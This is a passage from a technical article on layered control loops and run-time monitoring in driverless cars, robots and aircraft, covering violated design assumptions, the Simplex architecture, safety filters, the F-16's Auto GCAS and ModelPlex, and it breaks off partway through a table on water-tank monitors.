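# Layered control and run-time monitoring of violated assumptions in autonomous systems

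## Control loops, monitors and the assumptions they rest on

In layered control, engineers stack several control loops in a machine that steers itself, such as a driverless car, drone, aircraft on autopilot or mobile robot, so that a slower or more trusted loop supervises or overrides another. They combine this with run-time monitoring, in which a component called a monitor checks whether a stated condition still holds while the machine operates. Engineers use both because they have to design the machine on assumptions about sensors, brakes, weather and people, and some of those assumptions turn out to be false once it is in use.

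A control loop is a repeated cycle of measuring, comparing with a goal and acting. A room thermostat, for example, measures the air temperature, compares the reading with the 20 °C set on its dial, switches the heating on or off, and starts again. It also depends on the air around its thermometer being about as warm as the rest of the room, a condition that the dial does not show. If a lamp under the thermostat warms that air, the room gets cold even though every part of the loop still works.

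### The stack of loops

A driverless car needs more than one loop because its tasks run at very different speeds. Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, describe a three-layer pattern that recurs across robots, aircraft and power grids. The top layer decides where to go. The middle layer plans a trajectory, and the bottom layer makes the machine follow it. The planner passes a reference trajectory down, and the size of the tracking error comes back up. At the bottom the arithmetic has to be simple, and the commonest correction is

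correction = −Kp (q − r) − Kd (q̇ − ṙ)

where q is the measured position, r the planned position, the dotted letters are the corresponding speeds, and Kp and Kd are fixed gains. The formula contains only errors and no picture of the surroundings. A motor controller can therefore evaluate it more than 1,000 times a second, the rate that Matni and colleagues give for this layer. For the same reason, the loop will follow a path into a wall as accurately as a path around it.

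One level up, control loops in cars commonly run about 100 times a second. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture Using a Kinematic Bicycle Model* (2018) justifies that rate by noting that control left uncorrected for 50 to 100 milliseconds is less robust to errors in the vehicle model. The test car in *Bridging the Gap between Open Source Software and Vehicle Hardware for Autonomous Driving* (2019) runs its trajectory controller at the same rate on a separate real-time computer. Only that computer can access the vehicle's controls, so the car can hold its course briefly if the planning computers stall.

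Planning is about ten times slower. *COLA* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2023) profiled Baidu Apollo, a widely used self-driving platform, and found planning times on the scale of 100 milliseconds. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (Parsa, Han and Choi, 2026) still works with ten plans a second and a limit of 100 milliseconds for immediate reactions. It allows 300 milliseconds for slower deliberation, but only where a faster reactive fallback runs on board. (A fallback is any action taken to reach a safer state after a monitor reports a problem.) That condition matters for the newest driving models, which put vision, language and action into one large network, because by the paper's calculation generating their output alone takes about 114 milliseconds on 2025 hardware, which is already over the limit for immediate reactions.

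The safety monitor runs alongside these loops. In some designs, known as run-time assurance, it can also replace or correct the commands of an unverified controller. The loops outside the vehicle consist largely of people. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) treats a company's safety management and the regulator above it as further cycles of observation and adjustment. The company checks whether its safety case still holds. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. The regulator checks whether the industry's actual risk matches what companies predicted.

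| Loop | What it measures | What it changes | Typical time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuator control | Motor position and speed | Motor force | 1 millisecond or less |
| Trajectory tracking | Gap between planned and actual path | Steering, acceleration, braking | About 10 milliseconds |
| Planning | Road layout and other road users | The path for the next few seconds | About 100 milliseconds |
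| Safety monitor | A stated condition | Permission to continue, or a fallback | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds for collision hazards |
| Remote staff | Camera views and requests for help | Advice, route, permission to proceed | Seconds to minutes |
| Company safety management | Incidents, interventions, near misses | Software, procedures, service area | Days to months |
| Regulator | Company reports, accident investigations | Permits, recalls, rules | Weeks to years |

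The figures for the human loops are orders of magnitude only, and a serious accident can shorten any of them.

### How assumptions fail

An assumption, in the sense that matters here, is a condition on the system or its surroundings that must hold for the safety argument to hold. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, gave the idea a compact form. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, writes the core of a safety case as a theorem:

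A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

The design S provably meets the requirement R if the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold. If any assumption is false, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the machine.

Rushby expected violated assumptions to become the primary source of failure in certified software. He argues that engineers test flight-critical code so thoroughly against its written requirements that individual software units almost always meet them. The serious errors that remain tend to be in the requirements themselves or in how the parts work together. He supports this with experience and a handful of aircraft incidents, but doesn't count failures by cause. His argument also concerns software built to explicit requirements. It applies only in part to learned components, because a neural network trained on examples has no such complete specification to conform to. The incidents do show three different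 ways an assumption can fail.

Some assumptions are wrong from the start. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines although it had plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the transfer of fuel between tanks, and the one that ranked as healthier sent the commands. Both had known faults that day, and the healthier one could not transmit on the data bus, so its commands never reached the pumps. The backup system stayed off because the computers did not report that both had failed. Rushby traces the problem to faulty requirements, because the selection rule was based on the assumption that the healthier computer could deliver its output.

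Other assumptions hold until something changes. The designers of a Boeing 777's air data and inertial unit wrote its restart procedure on the assumption that at most one accelerometer would be faulty. On 1 August 2005, near Perth, the unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers, and the autopilot made a series of wild manoeuvres in response to essentially random inputs. Changes in a system's surroundings can also violate assumptions, even when its software has stayed the same for years.

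An assumption may also be true in some operating contexts and false in others, where an operating context is the conditions the system is working in, such as place, weather, light, traffic and task. The display system of an Airbus A300 treated any indicated roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, which is reasonable in ordinary flight. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a major upset, and the aircraft was actually rolling that fast. The system reset and the displays went blank. Developers of driverless cars try to contain this problem by declaring an operational design domain, the set of operating contexts for which they designed the system. This helps only if something detects when the car has left that domain.

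### Known gaps and unknown unknowns

A monitor cannot address every kind of uncertainty. Burton and McDermid call measurable randomness aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a range sensor's readings scatter around the true distance, and engineers can attach a probability to the scatter. Epistemic uncertainty comes from inadequate models of the world. If developers know about the inadequacy, for example because they have hardly tested in snow, they can gather data or keep the car out of snow. The hardest case is ontological uncertainty, where the model omits something relevant without anyone knowing. Hazardous conditions missed in this way are called unknown unknowns. Under ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, developers should argue that such conditions are sufficiently unlikely. Burton and McDermid object that the standard gives no guidance on how to set that probability, and they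 expect some unknown conditions to remain in any complex system.

A monitor for a named condition cannot close this gap by itself, because someone first has to name the condition and choose a signal and a threshold for it. Burton and McDermid further argue that if engineers can define the conditions under which a supervising component should step in, they could have built the main system to handle those conditions. On their view, the supervisor protects against unforeseen events only if it relies on a fundamentally different model from the system it monitors, and they concede that such a model is difficult to find. There are still weaker reasons for having a supervisor. It can be tuned for safety while the main system is tuned for usefulness, and two dissimilar components are less likely to fail together.

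Even a known condition may be hard to check directly. Rushby points out that a monitor on the 777 could not simply have counted the faulty accelerometers, because it is not always feasible to detect which components are faulty. He suggests recording how software behaves in testing and raising an alarm whenever its behaviour in service differs from that record. This method needs no list of causes, but it cannot distinguish an error from a harmless situation that the tests never covered, so in many cases the sensible response is to log the event.

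Checking consequences is usually more decisive. A car can compare its distance to the vehicle ahead with a minimum safe distance, whatever the reason for the shrinking gap. Liu and colleagues use a rule of this type, called responsibility-sensitive safety, which requires

d(reaction time) < buffer distance

where d is the distance by which the gap shrinks before the car responds, and the buffer is whatever gap exists beyond the safe minimum. A mattress falling from a lorry violates the rule just as a braking lorry does, even if no designer ever thought of mattresses. The A340 offers an aviation equivalent: Rushby proposes monitoring the minimum fuel level in the tanks that feed the engines, and a check on that level would respond to a shortage without anyone having imagined a silent data bus.

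Such checks still rest on assumptions. The sensors have to detect the mattress, and the safe-distance calculation assumes a certain braking force, which is not available on ice. The checks fail when a danger does not show up in the measured quantity or shows up too late.

### Two kinds of error and a time budget

A missed detection is a failure of the monitored condition that raises no alarm, as with the A340's backup logic. A false alarm is a report of a failure that has not occurred, as with the A300's displays. The A300 case shows that a false alarm can do more damage than the fault the monitor was meant to catch. Moving a monitor's threshold usually makes one of these errors less frequent and the other more frequent.

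A correct alarm can still come too late. Detection, decision and response together have to fit into the time before harm:

detection time + decision time + response time < time to harm

Liu and colleagues break the first two terms down for a driverless car. A hazard can appear up to 100 milliseconds before the next sensor frame captures it, if the sensor is a lidar (a laser range scanner) that produces ten frames a second. Each software module then adds computing time, and there are further delays when one computation has to wait for another. To measure how much delay the car could tolerate, they held back its commands by increasing amounts until it crashed. At 20 km/h, 10 metres behind a vehicle that brakes suddenly, the limit was 622 milliseconds. At 35 km/h it fell to 411. A vehicle cutting in 4.7 metres ahead left 236 milliseconds at 25 km/h, and a road user emerging from behind an obstruction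 3.9 metres ahead left 160.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, Apollo's average latency was 74 milliseconds, which is within all four limits, but its worst case was 203 milliseconds, which is too slow for the last one. Heavier traffic also lengthened the computation, so the delay tended to grow when there was least time to spare. Average latency is therefore a poor measure of whether a monitor or a planner is fast enough. Liu and colleagues also cite typical reaction times of 700 to 1,500 milliseconds for human drivers, which is too slow for remote staff to protect against a sudden cut-in, however good their video link.

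The response itself takes time, and stopping is not always safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety methods for robots and other physical AI systems, points out that an immediate halt can topple a balancing robot or endanger a person it is carrying. Setting down a load or retreating slowly may be safer, but this uses part of the same time budget.

### What a monitor's specification should contain

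*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* asks for five things to be fixed in advance for each monitored condition:

1. the assumption or constraint to monitor;
2. the signal that stands for it, and how often the monitor reads it;
3. the threshold or rule that decides when the assumption no longer holds;
4. the response, with a deadline;
5. the authority responsible for confirming or resolving the event.

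The list helps locate the faults in the A300's display logic. The assumption was that the roll data were sound, the signal was the indicated roll rate, and the threshold was 40 degrees per second. The response was a reset that removed the instruments when the pilots most needed them. The computer alone had authority, because the designers had hard-coded both the check and the reset. The assumption and signal were reasonable, but the threshold, response and authority were flawed.

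Monitors can also fail, and the survey lists incomplete coverage, stale data, wrong thresholds, interrupted service and operators swamped by alerts. It recommends that the specification cover what happens in these cases. It also recommends watching for slow deterioration, such as more frequent replanning or human intervention, even when no single event counts as a failure. Safety engineers call measurements that warn of rising risk "leading indicators".

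It is hard to establish how much of this happens in practice. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) asked developers how they monitor autonomous components at run time, but only 34 people answered that question. The most common method was checking that variables stay within expected ranges (29%), followed by monitoring requirements (21%) and checking that a commanded action had the intended result (16%). When a component misbehaved, the most common reaction was to notify a human operator (30%), ahead of handing over control to one (20%). Respondents could choose several answers, but the percentages for reactions add up to roughly 100, so they look like shares of all answers and probably understate how many people use each method.

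The sample is also old and weighted towards the space industry. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues collected the responses between April and June 2019 through personal contacts, mailing lists and conferences. Of the 99 respondents who named their industry, 40% worked in space and 9% in automotive. Only 12% of the autonomous components that respondents described used machine learning, compared with 35% that used hand-written rules. A range check on a variable is a more natural safeguard for such rules than for a neural network.

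## Switching to a trusted controller: Simplex and the F-16's ground-collision system

The best-known form of run-time assurance is Simplex, in which a simple, verified controller can take over from a more capable one that engineers cannot prove safe. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published its principle in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity".

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the Simplex idea with two sorting programs. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow program, Bubble Sort, always sorts correctly, but cannot prove this for a much faster program. They can still run the fast one inside a small verified wrapper that lets it rearrange the list but not add, delete or change items. The wrapper checks in a single pass that the output is in order, and a timer limits how long the fast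 program may take. If the output is late or wrong, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead, so the final answer is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

Steering commands are harder to check, because there is usually no quick test of whether turning a wheel two degrees to the left is right. Sha's method therefore checks the state a command would lead to. It allows even a clumsy command if the backup controller could still rescue the machine from that state, but switches to the backup if rescue might be impossible.

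Simplex needs an advanced controller, a backup controller and a decision module that switches between them. One cycle runs like this:

1. The sensors supply the current state, such as position, speed and heading.
2. The advanced controller computes a command.
3. The decision module predicts the state to which that command would lead by the next check.
4. If the backup controller can keep the machine safe from the predicted state, the decision module passes the command to the motors or brakes.
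5. If not, it sends the backup controller's command instead.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the safety proof in this arrangement does not depend on how the advanced controller works, so engineers can replace or retrain that controller without repeating the proof. The controller can be a neural network or even a person. Sha gives the example of a patient who presses a button for more morphine after surgery, where the pump has to be safe even though nobody can verify the patient.

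Sha also finds the principle in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had then been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older laws can handle.

The proof covers the simple parts. Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the advanced software cannot corrupt the backup, that the backup always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault in the designers' fault model. Faults outside that model remain a risk. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects a machine only from faults in the advanced controller. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, adds that physical damage can change how the machine responds, so a backup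 designed for the intact machine may no longer work. Sharing sensors with the advanced controller is another risk. On the 777 near Perth, a backup controller that read the two faulty accelerometers would have started from the same wrong values as the autopilot.

### States from which the backup can recover

A machine can be within all its limits and still be certain to exceed one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The decision module therefore has to use a smaller set of states, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls recoverable. A machine in a recoverable state will stay in recoverable states as long as the backup controller is in charge.

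For a machine that has to stay close to a target, such as a robot following a path, engineers often describe this set with a Lyapunov function, a kind of artificial energy:

V(x) = xᵀPx ≤ c

Here x is a list of errors, such as how far the robot is from its path and how far its heading is off. P is a grid of fixed weights that turns the list into a single number, V, which is zero when the robot is exactly on target and grows as the errors grow. Engineers choose P so that V keeps falling while the backup controller is in charge. They then choose a maximum value, c, so that every state with V no greater than c respects the safety limits. If the robot starts in one of these states, the backup controller keeps it among them. With two errors, these states form an ellipse on a graph.

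Hobbs and colleagues work this out for an object that the backup controller pulls back to the centre like a damped spring. Its position p and speed s must both stay between −1 and 1, and the function is

V = 1.2p² + 0.2ps + 1.1s², with c = 1

An object at rest at p = 0.9 gives V = 0.97 and is inside the set. An object at p = 0.95 moving outwards at s = 0.95 is still within both limits, but V is 2.26, and it will overshoot. If the object is at rest at p = 0.95, V is 1.08, so the decision module would switch, although the spring would pull the object back without breaking any limit. Engineers call such a set conservative. The ellipse is safe but smaller than it needs to be, so the backup controller takes over more often than necessary.

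The decision module can instead simulate, in each cycle, what would happen if the backup took over, and check that the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still for a car or circling at a safe height for an aeroplane. This avoids computing a large set in advance, usually covers more states, and copes better with changing surroundings. However, it takes more computing while the machine is moving, and prediction errors grow the further ahead it simulates.

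Some tasks also need a time limit on recovery. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) requires the backup controller to return the system to its normal operating region by a deadline while keeping it in the safe set.

### A car approaching a wall

A car is driving towards a wall at 10 m/s. Its advanced controller may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², its backup controller brakes at 5 m/s², and the decision module checks the situation every 0.1 seconds. The module has to allow for the worst command the advanced controller could give before the next check, which is full acceleration:

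distance covered before the next check = 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 m

speed at the next check = 10 + 2 × 0.1 = 10.2 m/s

braking distance from that speed = 10.2² / (2 × 5) = 10.40 m

The total is 11.41 m. If the wall is at least that far away, the advanced controller can stay in control for another tenth of a second. Otherwise, the backup controller has to brake now. Braking immediately from 10 m/s would take 10 m, so allowing the car to accelerate until the next check adds 1.41 m.

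The calculation assumes nothing about the advanced controller except its acceleration limit, but it depends on many other assumptions. Each example in the table changes only one assumption.

| Assumption | Example of failure | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| The speed reading is exact | The car is really doing 10.5 m/s | 12.51 m |
| The distance reading is exact and current | It is 0.5 m too long | A reading of 11.91 m |
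| Acceleration never exceeds 2 m/s² | A downhill slope raises it to 3 m/s² | 11.62 m |
| A check takes place every 0.1 s | The computer misses one check | 12.86 m |
| Checking and switching take no time, and the brakes reach full force at once | These delays add up to 0.2 s | 13.45 m |
| The brakes deliver 5 m/s² until the car stops | A wet road allows only 4 m/s² | 14.02 m |
| The wall stays where it is | It is a lorry rolling towards the car at 1 m/s | 13.55 m |
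| The car drives straight, and the distance starts at its front bumper | The sensor sits 1 m behind the bumper | A reading of 12.41 m |
| The sensors detect the wall | They miss a glass wall | No distance is enough |
| The switch works, and the advanced controller cannot block it | A software fault freezes the switch | No distance is enough |
| Stopping just short of the wall is safe | Another car is following too closely | No distance is enough |

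These errors can occur together. A wet downhill road lengthens the braking distance and raises the acceleration, and poor visibility may affect the distance reading. Engineers normally add a buffer for this, but its size is based on assumptions too.

### One-step prediction on a real robot

The car's decision module checks only one cycle ahead. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested that approach in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, using a wheeled robot for tasks such as delivering parcels in cities. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of a path, and its decision module ran every 0.05 seconds. It had two backup controllers, one that could recover from more states and one that was meant to recover faster. The researchers imitated a faulty advanced controller by reversing its steering commands.

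In a simulation that used the same equations as the safety analysis, looking one cycle ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres in 4,000 runs. In a more realistic simulation, with slipping wheels and noisy sensors, the robot strayed by up to 3.3 metres under the same rule. On the real robot, the largest deviations ranged from 5.4 to 11.4 metres, depending on the backup controller and the curve of the path.

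A longer prediction largely solved the problem. With ten cycles, or half a second, each backup controller on its own kept the real robot within 0.94 metres. When the system switched between the two, the robot still exceeded the limit three times, by up to 11 centimetres, even though the analysis had certified both. With fifteen cycles, the robot stayed within 0.68 metres in every configuration. Jäger and colleagues then tested a neural network trained on human driving as the main controller, with a prediction of twelve cycles. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres, and the network needed about one brief intervention per run.

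Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, well within the 50 available. The difficulty was that the equations left out wheel slip and motor delays. Jäger and colleagues found the workable number of cycles by trial, and they suggest including such effects in the safety analysis so that the number can be calculated. Until the analysis includes them, the proof applies only to the modelled robot, and the evidence that the real robot is safe comes from a modest number of test drives. Predicting further ahead also makes the backup take over earlier, which reduces the freedom that Simplex gives the advanced controller.

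### Handing control back

In the traditional form of Simplex, the backup controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. That is acceptable for a machine that can stop and wait for a technician, but most machines need to continue their task. A rule for handing control back must prevent chattering, in which control switches back and forth between the controllers at the edge of the recoverable set and wears out the motors or brakes.

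In the wall example, suppose the backup controller has stopped the car 50 centimetres from the wall. By the same arithmetic as before, accelerating from rest for 0.1 seconds and then braking moves the car only 1.4 centimetres. The decision module would therefore let the car start again and then brake again, and the car would jerk towards the wall.

Jäger and colleagues prevent this with a stricter threshold for returning control than for keeping it:

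V(x) ≤ αc, where α is between 0 and 1

With α = 0.8, the object on the spring would have to return to about 0.82 before the advanced controller could take over again. In their robot simulations, setting α to 0.8, 0.9 or 1 made no systematic difference. They attribute this to the symmetrical shape of the robot's recoverable set and expect that other machines may need the margin.

There are other ways to set the condition. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) chose a low threshold by experiment, so that the backup controller brings the machine close to its resting point first. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a dwell time, a minimum period between switches. Hobbs and colleagues also mention systems in which a human operator assesses the problem and then returns control. That is the most cautious option if nobody knows why the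 backup took over, because a low value of V shows only that the machine has recovered, and the fault in the advanced controller may still be there.

### Retraining the advanced controller

The Neural Simplex Architecture, a version of Simplex for advanced controllers that are neural networks, deals with such faults by retraining. When the network produces a command from which the backup could not recover, the backup takes over, and the network is retrained on the mistake before it regains control. The architecture's developers tried it on a ground rover among obstacles and on an artificial pancreas.

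*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) describes the procedure in detail. The software gives the rejected command a negative reward and adds it to a pool of training examples. It then continues training the network by reinforcement learning, in which the network adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. In one variant, the software also records the backup controller's actions and their results while it is in charge. The pool starts with the examples from the network's original training, which new ones gradually replace, so the continued training is more stable and can begin almost at once.

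Retraining is meant to improve the machine's performance by reducing the number of switches. Safety still depends on the decision module and the backup, so the modified network does not need its own proof. The weak point is that the network learns about danger only through the decision module's model. If the brakes are worse than the model assumes, a command that comes too late is treated as recoverable and is not penalised. The network also learns to avoid safe manoeuvres if the model is too cautious.

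### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Switching is abrupt. The car may accelerate at full power until it is 11.41 metres from the wall, and then it brakes as hard as it can. Hobbs and colleagues note that passengers may find this unpleasant. Safety filters are a gentler form of run-time assurance, because they change the advanced controller's command only as far as safety requires. In each cycle, the filter looks for the command u that is closest to the original one and satisfies a condition, here in its simplest form:

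ḣ(x, u) + γh(x) ≥ 0

The quantity h is a control barrier function, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. The first term is the rate at which h would change under the command u, and γ is a positive number that the engineers choose. Far from the edge, h is large and is allowed to fall quickly. As the machine gets closer to the edge, h must fall more slowly, and at the edge it must not fall at all.

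For the car, h can be the distance left over after braking, d − v²/(2 × 5). With γ = 1 per second, the condition becomes

acceleration ≤ 5 × (h/v − 1)

At 10 m/s, this gives the following limits:

| Distance to the wall | Distance left after braking, h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s², so the car's own limit of 2 applies |
| 24 m | 14 m | 2 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
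| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² (moderate braking) |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

The filter starts to restrict the car at 24 metres, more than twice the distance at which Simplex switches. With γ = 5, it would start at 12.8 metres and brake more sharply. Engineers can therefore adjust γ to choose how early and how gently the filter intervenes. Like the switch, the filter relies on a braking figure of 5 m/s².

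Hobbs and colleagues compared switches and filters in a simulation of a car accelerating towards a wall, with ten updates a second. Both allowed the car to use roughly the same range of positions and speeds, although the filters restricted it slightly more because of the γ term. One kind of filter needs no backup controller, but the hard part is then finding a suitable h for the whole safe set.

Jäger and colleagues are more sceptical of filters. They say that for some machines, the search for the nearest safe command has no dependable upper limit on its computing time, and that sometimes no command satisfies all the conditions. They also say that filters can chatter, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe region switch the condition on and off. Hobbs and colleagues say that filters eliminate chattering. Both may be right, since a filter that responds smoothly in an exact model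 can still react to sensor noise. A simple switch is easier to verify and to run on a small computer, while a filter suits machines that spend much of their time near their limits.

### Assured loops that conflict

Many machines need protection from several dangers, and proving that each protection works on its own does not prove that they all work together. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to cross a geofence, the electronic boundary of its permitted airspace. The maneuver that avoids the ground can take the aircraft across the geofence.

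Engineers can design a single system that considers both dangers when it selects a manoeuvre. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System does this for collisions with the ground and with other aircraft, but it takes much more money and time. Engineers can also keep the monitors separate and have the aircraft respond to the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture does this. Each part is easier to verify, but the aircraft may cross the geofence while climbing to avoid the ground.

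F3269, ASTM International's standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft, allows for several recovery functions. Hobbs and colleagues say that the original version, based on Simplex, was the first ASTM standard on the subject, and that a second version made room for filters. The standard matters because the usual certification rules are a poor fit for learned controllers. In commercial aviation, developers must show that their safety constraints hold for every failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. With run-time assurance, most of that work shifts to the backup, the monitor and the switching logic, though Hobbs and colleagues warn that developers still need some confidence in the advanced controller itself. They also say that researchers are still studying how best to combine several recoveries, so a design can follow the standard's architecture and still face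 the geofence problem.

Conflicts can also develop after every check has passed. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, September 2026) describes such a case in a mobile phone network. To save energy, one controller decides to switch off a radio carrier, a block of spectrum that carries phone traffic. This decision is sound if traffic stays low, the remaining capacity is sufficient and no other controller needs the carrier. Before the command takes effect, a second controller predicts a surge in traffic and requests more capacity. Neither controller has made a mistake, but together they could leave the network short of capacity.

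Belter and Głąbowski propose attaching to each decision d the assumptions α behind it and its dependencies δ, such as shared resources. (This α has nothing to do with the hand-back threshold.) They define validity for a particular time t:

Valid(d, t) = State(t) ⊨ α and Dependencies(t) ≈ δ

The decision is valid while the network's state satisfies the assumptions and the dependencies have not changed significantly. A separate monitor checks this again before the command takes effect. It can accept, modify, delay or reject a command, or reverse one that has already taken effect. In the example, it reduces the carrier's power instead of switching the carrier off, because keeping the service running takes priority over saving energy.

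This scenario is hypothetical, and Belter and Głąbowski leave experiments to future work. They cite earlier research on open radio networks, where independently developed control programs interfered with each other and reduced performance. An extra check would have to be very fast, because some of these networks' control loops act within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The more basic difficulty is that someone has to know the assumptions. For a neural network, Belter and Głąbowski suggest recording the conditions in which it made a decision and treating the decision as valid only while those conditions last. This doesn't require knowing how the neural network reached the decision, but it could lead to many unnecessary rejections.

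### Auto GCAS: a backup for the pilot

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a run-time assurance system in which a human pilot acts as the advanced controller. It entered service in autumn 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016.

The student passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover, as he passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. Around the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

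The system repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment, and compares it with a stored digital map of terrain heights plus a safety buffer. If the path runs into the buffered terrain, the system starts the recovery. It ends the recovery and returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

The F-16 version has only one recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g. Engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, and it needs little computing, though one calculated for each situation might be more efficient. Pilots also recognise the fixed manoeuvre from their training, which Hobbs and colleagues list among the reasons pilots came to trust the system.

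#### Why preventing collisions came third

The developers of the collision avoidance system gave first priority to doing no harm, second to not interfering with the pilot, and only third to preventing collisions.

To do no harm, the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is too high, or when the aircraft is too slow. It must also stay inactive when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues explain that with a faulty navigation system, the aircraft might roll upside down and pull into the ground. The pilot must always be able to interrupt a recovery.

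To avoid interfering with the pilot, the system must not start a recovery during landing, when the aircraft is supposed to fly towards the ground. The pilot can switch the system off or select a mode with smaller buffers for low-level flight. Most importantly, the system has to wait until an alert pilot would already have reacted.

In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers measured timing by how much longer the aircraft could continue before a recovery would only just scrape the ground. From the study, they decided that a recovery with less than 1.5 seconds remaining doesn't count as a nuisance. At the average rate of descent in the Arizona dive, an F-16 loses about 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds, so a small timing error uses up a lot of height.

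The developers had good reason to be so strict about false alarms. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. A system that activates earlier might catch more dangerous dives but protect fewer pilots, because more of them might turn it off. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the balance is different for lift doors, where a false alarm only reopens the door but a missed detection can injure someone.

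#### The assumptions behind a recovery

Like the car's 11.41 metres, the moment of recovery depends on several assumptions. The navigation system has to report the right position and attitude, and the terrain map has to be accurate enough for the place. The aircraft needs enough speed and an undamaged airframe to pull 5 g. The pilot must have left the system on and must not interrupt it by mistake. If the map contains only terrain, the prediction doesn't account for a new mast on a hilltop.

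Auto GCAS monitors some of these assumptions, including the health of its subsystems, the speed and the angle of attack. When one of them fails, the system stands down. This follows from putting "do no harm" first, and it prevents the system from flying a healthy aircraft into a hill because of a bad sensor. It also returns all responsibility to the pilot, who may be unconscious, as in Arizona, and unable to act. The design therefore protects much better against a pilot's failure in a healthy aircraft than against a pilot's failure and a technical fault at the same time.

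Hobbs and colleagues cite a reliability of 98% for Auto GCAS and report that knowing this figure increased test pilots' trust. The figure alone is not enough to tell whether the other 2% consists of missed collisions, needless recoveries or periods when the system was unavailable, which have very different consequences.

#### What a count of saves can and cannot show

The Arizona case is convincing because the pilot was unconscious, the descent was extremely fast and a video is public. A longer list of such cases would be good evidence that the system can work in operational flying, but it would not show how often the system fails.

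Counting a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without Auto GCAS. If the pilot was awake and already starting to pull up, a reviewer has to decide whether he would have avoided the ground. The number of saves also depends on how many aircraft have the system, how much they fly and how dangerous their missions are. A rising count could mean that the system is working well, or that pilots are getting into trouble more often, perhaps because they rely on it and take greater risks.

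Above all, a count of saves leaves out crashes, including those that happen while the system is switched off or inactive because of a fault. A better measure would compare ground collisions per flight hour on similar missions before and after the system entered service. Investigators would also have to record for each crash whether Auto GCAS was on, whether one of its own rules kept it inactive, and whether it began a recovery too late. Under its requirements, the system must record data about every recovery it starts, but to judge the rules that keep it inactive, investigators also need data on the dangerous dives in which it never started one.

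## Checking a proof's assumptions during operation: ModelPlex

Auto GCAS monitors some of the assumptions it depends on, such as a working navigation system, because its developers thought to check them. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for machines with a formal safety proof, which derives the checks from the proof. The proof is about a mathematical model, for example of a car that always brakes at 5 m/s², so it applies to the real machine only while the machine behaves like the model.

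These models are called hybrid because they combine a computer's step-by-step decisions with continuous motion. Before the machine goes into service, engineers use a theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks mathematical proofs, to show that every possible run of the model is safe. While the machine operates, monitors compare it with the model, and a fallback takes over if the two no longer match. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares this arrangement with Simplex. The ModelPlex monitors have their own proof of correctness, and they check the behavior of the machine and its surroundings as well as the controller's commands.

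### Three monitors for a water tank

Mitsch and Platzer explain the method with a water tank that must not overflow. A controller measures the water level x and sets the flow f at least once every ε seconds. If m is the maximum level, the model allows

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

The tank may drain at up to 1 litre per second, but it may fill only at a rate that would just bring it to the top by the next decision. Suppose it holds 10 litres, contains 9.6, and has a controller that runs every second. The highest permitted inflow is then 0.4 litres per second. ModelPlex generates three monitors for such a system:

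| Monitor | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
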